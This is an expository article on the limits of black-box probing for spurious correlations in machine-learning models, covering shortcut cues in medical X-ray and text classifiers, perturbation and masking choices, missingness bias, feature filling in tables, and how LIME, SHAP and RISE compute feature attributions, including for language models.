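# Limits of black-box statistical probing for spurious correlations in large foundation models

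## Spurious correlations and how black-box probing looks for them

A machine-learning model picks up patterns from its training examples, and some of the patterns that help it there have nothing to do with the task. Black-box statistical probing, the older way of looking for these patterns, varies the inputs and analyses the outputs statistically, without looking inside the model. Suppose a model is trained to spot arthritis in knee X-rays, some of which carry a small tag with a hospital's initials. If most of the arthritis cases in the training data came from one hospital, the model can score well by reading the tag and ignoring the bone. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar case, in which an engineer receives a model without knowing that it relies on a tag.

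The link between the tag and the diagnosis is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The tag is the cue, the part or property of an input that carries the correlation. A cue can also be a photograph's background or a writing style. A model relies on a cue if adding or removing it, while keeping everything else the same, changes the model's output.

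A model can encounter a spurious correlation in training without coming to rely on it, so reliance has to be measured separately. Adebayo and colleagues measure it by adding the cue to inputs that lack it and that the model does not already assign to the class the cue accompanied in training. The score is the share of these inputs that the model then assigns to that class. If the cue is a tag with a hospital's initials and the class is a knee diagnosis, a score near 1 means that adding the tag is nearly always enough to change the model's output to that diagnosis. This kind of calculation cannot determine whether a correlation is spurious. Someone who knows the field has to judge whether a hospital's initials have any bearing on the state of a knee.

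### Why a high test score does not reveal them

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training. The held-back X-rays come from the same hospitals as the training X-rays and have the same tags, so a model that relies on the tags passes the test.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two institutions and 0.815 on images from a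 separate hospital network in Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the two-hospital test, so the network's 0.931 is weaker evidence that it had learned to detect pneumonia than it first appears.

They then set the pneumonia rates by choosing which patients to include in the data. When the rate was 5% at both sites, the network scored about the same on held-back images (0.739) as on images from Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-back score rose to 0.899, but the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

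The same team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the two main sites. Heat maps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heat maps show that a network could use the token to identify the hospital, but not whether the pneumonia network used it.

A tougher test set can expose a model's reliance on spurious correlations if the tester knows what to control for. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. When test patients with and without fractures were matched on patient traits such as age, sex and recent falls, and on hospital variables such as the scanner, the AUC dropped to 0.52, close to chance. Image models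 do not always fail this way. Another group's fracture detector had an AUC of 0.99 on a similar test, although fewer variables were available for matching.

Researchers at Dartmouth Health chose a task that there is no valid way to perform. They trained small networks to predict, from knee X-rays alone, which patients avoid beer and which avoid refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025).

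Text classifiers can have the same problem as X-ray models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. It relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. On a new set of web pages, split equally between the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained after someone removed many of these words was less accurate on the held-out messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that generalized worse.

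Testing a model on data from a new source catches some spurious correlations, but only those that don't hold in the new data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models trained to detect COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. But technicians positioned patients differently in COVID and non-COVID images in both collections, so some of the remaining performance may also depend on a spurious cue.

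### Black-box probing in five steps

These scores don't measure what happens when only the cue changes. Finding that out requires intervening on the input, and the methods for doing so depend on how much of the model the tester can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, run the system on them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) and its gradients (how the output would shift under tiny changes). The paper also describes grey-box access, in which the tester gets only some of the internal information.

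The word "probing" can mislead here. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use it for training a small classifier, often a "linear probe", on a model's activations to see what information they hold. That technique needs access to the internals. Black-box probing involves no activations at all, and its procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the input features to test. An input feature is any unit that the tester can vary, such as a word, a sentence, an image patch or a column in a table.
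2. Change them. Each deliberate change is a perturbation: masking a word, say, or blurring a region.
3. Query the model, which means running it on each changed input and recording the output.
4. Summarise the outputs, usually as one number per feature for its share in the result.
5. Infer what the model relies on.

DeGrave and colleagues did all of this with their COVID models. They chose the marker that labels the left or right side of the body, because heat maps had repeatedly highlighted it and its style differed between the COVID and non-COVID images. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker of the kind more common among COVID patients raised the models' predicted odds of COVID, and a marker of the other kind lowered them.

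Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a model's output, so the researchers also swapped random patches of the same size. The markers changed the output significantly more than the patches did. Without that comparison, the change in output would have been much weaker evidence that the model relies on the markers. It also helped that the researchers suspected the markers before they started.

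### From sensitivity analysis to LIME and SHAP

The procedure is older than modern neural networks. Engineers working with simulations have long used sensitivity analysis, which in its simplest form means changing one input slightly, holding the others fixed, and measuring how much the output changes. In 2001 the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one variable varies across its range while the others keep the values they have in the data. The same year, Leo Breiman's paper on random forests described permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when one column of the data is shuffled so that its values no longer match their rows.

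Those methods suit tables, where a column means the same thing in every row, but what a pixel shows changes from image to image. In a 2014 paper, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed at each position. If covering a dog's face made "dog" much less likely, the face mattered to the prediction. The method became known as occlusion.

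Other researchers fitted a simple model, called a surrogate, to the outputs of a complicated one and then examined the surrogate instead. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik did this with decision trees in 1996. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, combines perturbation with a surrogate that only has to match the model near a single input. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the features.

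LIME is known partly for an experiment with wolves and huskies, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people could tell. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

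The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the image regions that had counted towards each answer, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student's replies mentioned snow or the background.

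After the explanations, the number of the 27 who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named the snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

That is a large shift, and the students were also much surer of the answer the second time. But nearly half had already suspected the snow from ten photographs and two telling mistakes. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from being asked again. Snow is also an easy cue because it fills a large part of the picture and anyone can name it.

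Retellings of the experiment tend to omit how it was set up. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a 2019 review, cites as a "classic example" a model that learned to associate wolves with snow and dogs with grass, but does not mention that the experimenters chose the photographs to create this association. Adebayo and colleagues describe the experiment as exposing a fault in Inception itself, but the fault was in a small classifier on top of it. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can help people notice a visible cue, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary models learn such cues.

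### What stays opaque, and why the tools moved to larger models

The students now knew which part of the picture affected the output, but not what the classifier computed from it. It could have been responding to whiteness, to brightness low in the frame or to the texture of snow, and the researchers' description, "snow (or light background at the bottom)", doesn't settle which. A model can therefore remain opaque even after a test successfully identifies which inputs matter.

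The metal token was a strong clue for the hospital-naming network of Zech and colleagues, but far from the only one. When they divided the images into 49 regions, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. A tester who covered the token and saw no change in the answer could easily conclude that the network had not been using it. Casper and colleagues add that a tester working from outside cannot study the parts of a system separately, and so has difficulty telling a filter that screens the answers from the model that wrote them.

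Opacity of this kind matters more when many applications share one model. A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini, is a large model trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on medical imaging, warns that a shortcut in such a model's learned representations can spread to the tasks built on top of it. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists several shortcuts that language models take, including treating words like "no" and "never" as a sign that one sentence contradicts another, and expecting an answer in the position where it usually appeared in training.

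Researchers carried the older tools over to foundation models largely because the tools require little access to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to work on any classifier, "even ones that are yet to be proposed". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly argues that black-box audits can be applied regardless of a model's inner workings, and that running a system many times is easy. Often researchers had no alternative. Casper and colleagues noted in early 2024 that some leading developers kept most details of their models private, and that outside audits of those systems had mainly examined inputs and outputs.

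The approach carries over to some foundation models. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper about software that edits signs of disease into chest X-rays, applied it to existing foundation models for reading such images. Adding one disease to a clear X-ray also raised the predicted probability of others, which the paper treats as a sign of possible shortcuts. These models return a probability for each disease, as the classifiers of 2016 did. A language model returns text, so anyone analysing its outputs statistically must first decide what to count. Word probabilities would be the natural choice, but Casper and colleagues class them as grey-box information, which a tester with strictly black-box access does not have.

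## Changing the input: what is varied and what replaces it

Before collecting outputs, a tester has to choose which part of the input to change and what to replace it with. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how the method removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the feature's influence. A mistake in the removal affects everything the tester computes afterwards.

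In text, the unit being varied can be as small as a token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes as one item. The unit's size matters because covering one letter of a hospital tag on an X-ray may leave the tag readable, while covering the quarter of the image that contains the tag also hides some of the bone.

The replacement matters at least as much. Suppose a language model rates loan applications, and one of them reads "Emily, a nurse, needs a car loan." A tester who suspects that the name affects the rating has several options:

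- Deleting the name shows how the model rates an application without one.
- A mask token, which is a placeholder for a hidden word, shows how it rates an application with a visible gap. Few real applications have one.
- Swapping "Emily" for "Greg" compares two names. If the rating changes, something about the names matters, but it could be the age or social class they suggest and not gender.
- A paraphrase such as "Emily works as a nurse and would like to borrow money for a car" keeps the name and the facts, so it tests whether wording matters.

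The rating could change after the deletion and stay the same after the swap, and the two results would not contradict each other.

The result of removing a hospital's initials from the corner of a knee X-ray can depend on what replaces them. A black rectangle hides the initials but adds a shape that ordinary X-rays may not contain. Blurring makes them unreadable but leaves a bright smudge, which a model may still respond to if it relies on the presence of any tag. Inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with plausible content, comes closer to an X-ray that never had a tag. Pasting in another hospital's initials tests whether it matters which hospital the tag names. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports no common understanding of the best way to erase information from an image. It favours inpainting and blurring, but warns that the choice of inpainter or blurring method can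 introduce new problems.

### Test inputs unlike anything in training

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave a photograph of a flatworm to ResNet-50, a widely used image network, which labelled it correctly. When they blacked out patches of the photograph, the network got the label wrong, whether the patches were the most relevant, the least relevant or chosen at random. Its wrong answers included "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". A photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network was probably responding more to the mask than to what remained of the worm.

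Missingness bias is the distortion in a model's predictions caused by removing part of its input. Blacking out a random half of each photograph in a large test set shifted one network's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter of an image removed, the predictions had little to do with its content.

This is a serious problem for LIME, which switches image regions off and on to find out which ones matter. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same network with eight different replacement colours. The regions it ranked highest under one colour agreed with those under another little more than random selections would, so the choice of colour alone could change which parts of a picture a tester identifies as important.

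A vision transformer avoided much of this problem because it processes an image as a set of patches, so the researchers could drop patches without replacing them. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or gave a label that suited the remaining patches. But dropping patches requires changing how the model runs, which a tester with strictly black-box access cannot do.

A transformer can also fail if the tester can only paint over the patches. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Taken at face value, this result would imply that the healthy tissue had been evidence of the tumour. The drift towards "healthy" persisted when the masking spared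 the central patches, where the tumour was most likely to be.

The bias measure compares how often the model predicts each class on clean inputs (p) and after random removals (q). It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of q × ln(q/p), and is zero when the proportions stay the same. If a model divides clean scans evenly between "tumour" and "healthy" but calls 90% of the masked ones healthy, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The measure counts any change in the proportions as bias, which is only partly fair, because masking half of a scan hides some tumours and a good model should then predict "healthy" more often.

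Sridhar and colleagues ran similar tests on medical exam questions, replacing words with a made-up placeholder, and on tables, filling removed cells with the column's average. Other replacements had inconsistent effects. A simple correction to the model's output scores, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on clean ones, often worked as well as or better than retraining the model. The correction needs a score for every class, which some commercial language models do not provide. Because test inputs differ from ordinary ones, a developer can also build a model that hides its use of race or gender from these tests.

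Removing words has a similar effect to removing patches. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that deleting one word from each example reduced a text classifier's accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16.38 points. Part of that loss is legitimate, because deleting a word such as "dull" can remove a review's only criticism of the film. The drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the loss comes from missing evidence and how much from the strangeness of the altered sentences.

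Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that this objection is too weak. With a particular trained model, they argue, the tester's replacement of words clearly caused the change in output. Their own objection is that people misinterpret a feature's score by expecting it to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model learns to rate the sentiment of single words, and a tester measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which was not in the training data for that task. Nothing in those data determined that output, so it depends largely on the training settings and the random numbers used to start training.

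I think that argument is better because it explains why a real measurement can still mislead.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words. Using the mask token, or making the model's attention skip the word, reduced accuracy least. Averaging the output over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural sentences. One likely reason is that a plausible word adds new evidence. For example, any word that fills the gap in "the film was ___" gives the review a new opinion. Training the models on inputs with most of the words removed nearly eliminated the differences between methods, but lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. However, an outside tester usually can't retrain the model, and a retrained model would differ from the one people use.

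### Features that occur together

The problem is easy to calculate for tabular data, where a tester who removes a column has to fill it, usually with values from other rows. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the two standard ways to do this. Marginal filling, also called interventional, draws values from the whole dataset, regardless of what the rest of the row contains. Conditional filling, also called observational, draws values only from rows that match the features the tester has kept.

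Suppose a model uses two columns, a blood test (positive or negative) and a hospital (A or B). It outputs 1 if the test is positive and 0 if it is negative, and it ignores the hospital. Half the patients test positive and half are at hospital A, but the two go together: 90% of the patients at A test positive, against 10% at B. For a patient at A with a positive test, the average outputs are:

| What the tester keeps | Marginal filling | Conditional filling |
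|---|---|---|
| Neither column | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hospital only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Blood test only | 1 | 1 |
| Both columns | 1 | 1 |

With marginal filling, knowing the hospital does not change the average, which is correct for a model that ignores the hospital. With conditional filling, knowing the hospital raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9, because the filled-in blood tests are mostly positive. The tester could then report a spurious correlation that the model does not use. Conditional filling can just as easily make a model look more sensible than it is. If the model read only the hospital, conditional filling would attribute some of the hospital's effect to the blood test.

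*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) uses the example of an irrelevant feature to argue for marginal filling. The tester has a causal question, how the output changes when someone sets a feature to a new value, but conditional filling reflects what tends to accompany that value in the data. The paper warns researchers against "improving" SHAP with better approximations of the conditional version.

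Marginal filling, however, overrepresents rare combinations. Only 10% of the patients at hospital A have a negative test, but marginal filling gives a negative test to half of the rows that keep hospital A. With a stronger correlation, most of those rows would describe patients who hardly exist, and the model's output for them could be as arbitrary as "crossword puzzle" for a flatworm. Conditional filling avoids such rows, but it does so by reintroducing the correlation.

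*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither method is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that marginal filling leaves out indirect effects. If a hospital's practices affect the blood test, moving a patient would change both columns, and marginal filling would miss the change in the blood test. This matters to someone who wants to know what would happen to the patient, but much less to someone who wants to know whether the model uses the hospital column. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the matter "a source of controversy". But if reliance means that the output changes when only the cue changes, marginal filling is the method that measures it.

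For numerical columns there is a partial way out. A partial dependence plot might set every applicant's age to 20 and leave the other columns alone, which creates 20-year-olds with 40 years of work experience. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid such extrapolation. The method has four steps:

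1. Divide the column's range into intervals. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which applies the method to a medical prediction model, uses 20.
2. For each row in an interval, set the value to the interval's lower edge and then to its upper edge, keep the other columns as they are, and record the difference in output.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right and shift the resulting curve so that it centres on zero.

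The method might set a 61-year-old's age to 60 and then to 62, but never to 20. The other columns stay fixed during each change, so the curve for age does not include the effect of work experience. Each interval still needs enough rows, but wide intervals bring back some of the extrapolation. If two columns are almost perfectly correlated, even a short step can produce an unrealistic row. The method also needs ordered values, so it is of little use for words or image patches.

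### Cues that no edit isolates

A cue is harder to remove when it is spread across the input, as gender can be in a loan application. After a tester deletes "she" and "her", the application may still mention a job as a nurse or membership of a netball club, and a model can infer gender from either. Deleting the job as well would remove information that a lender has good reason to consider.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, measured how much the choice of edit matters. They gave 1,000 loan applicants' profiles to several language models and recorded the probability of a "bad credit" rating. When they changed only the gender field, Llama-3.1-8B's average probability was 0.69 percentage points lower for women than for men. When they replaced the field with first names that belong almost exclusively to one sex, the gap was 4.26 points. For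 a finance model based on Llama 3, the direction of the gap reversed, with women's average 1.10 points higher than men's using the gender field but 1.84 points lower using names. For Qwen2.5-7B, names produced a slightly smaller gap than the field did.

A tester who tried only the gender field would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B made almost no use of gender. The larger figure, from inserting names, doesn't isolate the effect of gender either, because names convey other information too. Inserting them also altered the influence of other variables, such as credit history, more than changing the gender field did.

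Cyberey and colleagues found a sharper conflict when they asked models for verdicts in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American Language 2.91 points more often than speakers of mainstream English. When the prompt stated the defendant's race instead, it convicted black defendants 14.70 points less often than white ones. Both figures can be accurate, since a model may respond differently to the word "black" than to a dialect, but neither measures the model's racial bias in general.

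Dialect is also a cue spread over the whole input. No single word contains it, and rewriting a statement in another dialect changes its vocabulary and often its tone. Images have the same problem if one hospital's scanner produces slightly blurred pictures. Covering any one patch leaves the blur everywhere else, so a patch-by-patch test may miss it. A tester who already suspects the blur can add it to sharp images and watch the output, but blurring also destroys fine detail that a sound diagnosis may need. The output could therefore change either because the model uses blur as a cue or because that detail is gone.

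### Explanatory inversion

Even a sensible perturbation can produce a misleading explanation. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) uses the term "explanatory inversion" for explanations that rationalise an output after the fact instead of tracing how the inputs led to it. Its inversion score is higher when the feature scores depend more strongly on the output and reflect the inputs' effect on it less faithfully. The main text and the appendix define parts of the measure differently, so its exact values call for some caution.

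The paper tests LIME, SHAP and other methods on synthetic tables, images and texts, and finds them prone to inversion, particularly when a spurious cue is present. Inversion nearly disappears when the relationship between inputs and output is linear. The experimenters added the cue only at test time, so the models could not have learned it. The tests therefore show that an irrelevant cue can distort an explanation, but not whether the explanation would reveal a cue the model relies on.

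The proposed remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, adds a forward check that perturbs the features again to see whether the output responds as their scores imply. This reduced inversion by an average of 1.8 percentage points (0.95 for tables, 2.19 for images and 2.39 for text), but increased it in 4 of 15 comparisons. That is a small improvement for a method with a theoretical guarantee. Because the check also uses perturbations, a badly chosen replacement can still affect it.

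### When an edit is a real experiment

Despite these problems, changing inputs can show cause and effect. A tester can run a model on two versions of an input that differ in one respect, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time. If the output changes by more than it does between repeated runs on the same input, the edit caused the change. The tester can conclude this without knowing how the model works.

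The edit has to be concrete and produce a realistic input. Cyberey and colleagues are critical of black-box tests but accept that these tests work well for variables with definite values. Their example is a system that should reject job applicants without a PhD. A tester can change "PhD" to "master's degree", leave the rest of the application alone and check whether the decision changes. Both versions are applications an employer might receive.

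Counterfactual tests and contrast sets apply this idea to whole test collections. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which people who know a dataset make small edits to its test examples by hand, usually to change the right answer. For example, changing "a gripping film with a weak ending" to "a tedious film with a weak ending" should change the review from positive to negative. Other edits, such as changing the director's name, should not affect the answer. A model that gives the same answer after the first edit but a different one after the second is relying on the wrong part of the review, at least for that example.

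These tests avoid most of the problems caused by black patches and missing words, because a person has checked that the edited text still makes sense and decided what the right answer now is. This human work also makes them expensive. Software can paraphrase a sentence or swap a name thousands of times, but an edit that changes the right answer often needs someone who understands the task.

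## From many outputs to one score per feature: LIME and SHAP

Software can query a model on thousands of edited inputs, but the tester must then interpret thousands of outputs. Changing one feature at a time would produce fewer outputs, but it fails when a model has several clues to the same answer, as Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals did. LIME and SHAP instead change features in many combinations and condense the outputs into one score per feature. This score, also called an attribution, represents how much that feature contributed to the output.

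### LIME

LIME explains one output at a time. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave like a simple formula for inputs close to the one in question. Ribeiro and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as the words of a loan application or patches of similar pixels in an image. A list of ones and zeros records which parts a perturbed copy keeps.
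2. Make the perturbed copies. For each one, choose at random how many parts to keep, then which.
3. Query the model on every copy and record the output, such as the probability that it approves the loan.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ, the width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear surrogate that predicts the outputs from the ones and zeros, counting errors on heavily weighted copies the most. To keep the explanation short, a technique called lasso first picks a fixed number of parts, and a least-squares fit then sets their coefficients.

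The coefficients are the feature scores. If the name "Emily" has a coefficient of −0.05, the surrogate predicts an approval probability 0.05 lower with the name than without it.

The width sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as its distance from the original grows. For text, LIME can use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the lists of numbers that represent the two texts. In a text of nine different words, a copy that keeps only one word is at a distance of 2/3 from the original. With a width of 1, that copy has a weight of 0.64, nearly two-thirds the weight of a copy with one word missing. With a width of 0.25, its weight is below 0.001.

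Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME can't explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", the presence or absence of a patch can't explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. Blur from a hospital's scanner would cause the same problem. A linear surrogate also can't accurately approximate a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the input, so they suggest telling the user how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs.

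### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their rule for dividing credit from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had asked how players who earn something together should share it, and his answer was that each should get the average of what they add to the groups they could join. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is what they earn. The Shapley value of feature i is:

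φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the tester keeps the features in S and replaces the rest, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all n features are revealed one at a time in random order. Of the n! possible orders, |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! meet this condition.

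Shapley values partly solve the problem of redundant clues. Suppose any one of 36 regions of an image is enough to raise an output from 0 to 1. Removing a single region doesn't change the output, so every region would score zero on that test. If the regions are instead added in a random order, the first one accounts for the whole increase, so each has a Shapley value of 1/36, or about 0.03. A tester reading down a ranking could still overlook a hospital tag with a score that low.

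Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline, the reference input in which every feature has been replaced.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score does not fall.

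These conditions determine how the credit is divided once v(S) is known, but not how to replace the missing features. That choice matters as much here as it did for single edits. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) by conditional filling, then suggest simplifying the calculation by assuming the features are independent, which amounts to marginal filling.

Calculating SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. KernelSHAP estimates the values for black-box models. As in LIME, the tester draws subsets, queries the model on each and fits a linear surrogate, but KernelSHAP gives a subset of s features a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The smallest and largest subsets get the most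 weight because they come closest to isolating single features. A subset of one shows the effect of a feature alone, and a subset of nine shows the effect of removing one. LIME would give the subset of one the least weight. The KernelSHAP formula gives the empty and full subsets infinite weight, which in practice means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on both.

If the regression includes every subset, it returns the exact Shapley values, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) points out. Otherwise, the tester samples subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights and gets an estimate.

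### Heat maps from random masks

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) produces a heat map without fitting a surrogate. It starts with a 7 × 7 grid and switches each cell on or off at random. It then enlarges the grid into a soft-edged mask the size of the image, shifts the mask by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the switched-off areas. It repeats this with 4,000 to 8,000 masks per image, depending on the network, and records the class probability each time. A pixel's score is the average probability over all the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. In a photograph of sheep where the network also predicted "cow", the heat map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. Pixels that make no difference score about the average output over all masks, not zero, so a colour is meaningful only relative to the rest of the map. Some of the maps are noisy because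 a few thousand masks are a small sample of the possible ones.

### A finding and a tag

Suppose two models estimate the probability of a disease from an X-ray that may show a finding (a real sign of the disease) and may carry a hospital tag. The tag always affects the additive model's estimate, but it affects the gated model's estimate only when the finding is present.

| Finding | Tag | Gated model | Additive model |
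|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Present | Absent | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Absent | Present | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Present | Present | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The tester wants to explain the output of 0.9 for an X-ray with both the finding and the tag, using an X-ray with neither as the baseline. With two features there are only two orders, and a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each. In the gated model, the finding adds 0.4 if it is revealed first (from 0.1 to 0.5) and 0.8 if it is revealed second (from 0.1 to 0.9), so its value is 0.6. The tag adds nothing if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. In the additive model, the finding adds 0.6 and the tag 0.2 in either order, so both models get the same scores.

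An unweighted linear fit to the four outputs gives the same numbers. Each feature's coefficient is the average output with the feature minus the average output without it. For the gated model, this is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the finding and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the tag.

The two models could lead a clinic to treat the same patient differently. Suppose the clinic's X-rays have no tag, and it follows up anyone with an output above 0.6. For a patient with the finding, the additive model outputs 0.7 and the clinic follows up, but the gated model outputs 0.5 and the clinic misses the patient. The scores don't show this difference because the gated model contains an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. The Shapley formula splits the interaction's value of 0.4 equally, adding 0.2 to each feature's score.

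Checking the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, helps only a little. The linear fit is perfect for the additive model. For the gated model, it is off by 0.1 at every point but still accounts for 91% of the variation in the outputs, which many testers would accept as good.

Ordinary language is full of such interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" flips the sentiment from positive to negative. Methods that give each word one score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. SPEX searches for such combinations directly.

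### Turning generated text into a number

LIME, SHAP and RISE need a numerical output for every query, so applying them to a language model requires a rule for converting its text into a number. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) call such a rule a scalarizer and compare several.

A tester with grey-box access to the model's token probabilities can measure how likely the model is to give its original answer after the input changes. The score is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Kang and colleagues use essentially the same measure.

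The score does not show what answer the model would now give instead. It falls when the model switches from "pneumonia" to "no disease", and it also falls when the model would still diagnose pneumonia but start the sentence differently. Averaging can also hide a large change in the word that matters. If the probability of the one decisive token in a twenty-token answer drops from 0.9 to 0.09, the average log-probability falls by 0.115. It would fall by about the same amount if every token became 11% less likely, which might only reflect a slight change of style.

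A tester who sees only text can compare the new answer with the original one. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease, then left out some symptoms and asked again. They used a separate model to compute an embedding of each answer, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The score was the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

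A similarity score measures how much an answer changed, but not in what way. A score of 0.8 could come from a different diagnosis or from a more cautious statement of the same one. "The tumour is benign" and "the tumour is malignant" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words, so an embedding model may rate them as similar even though the diagnoses are opposite. Any such error in the embedding model carries over into the language model's feature scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried a model that estimates whether the original answer implies the new one. This should catch contradictions better, but the feature scores still depend on a second model.

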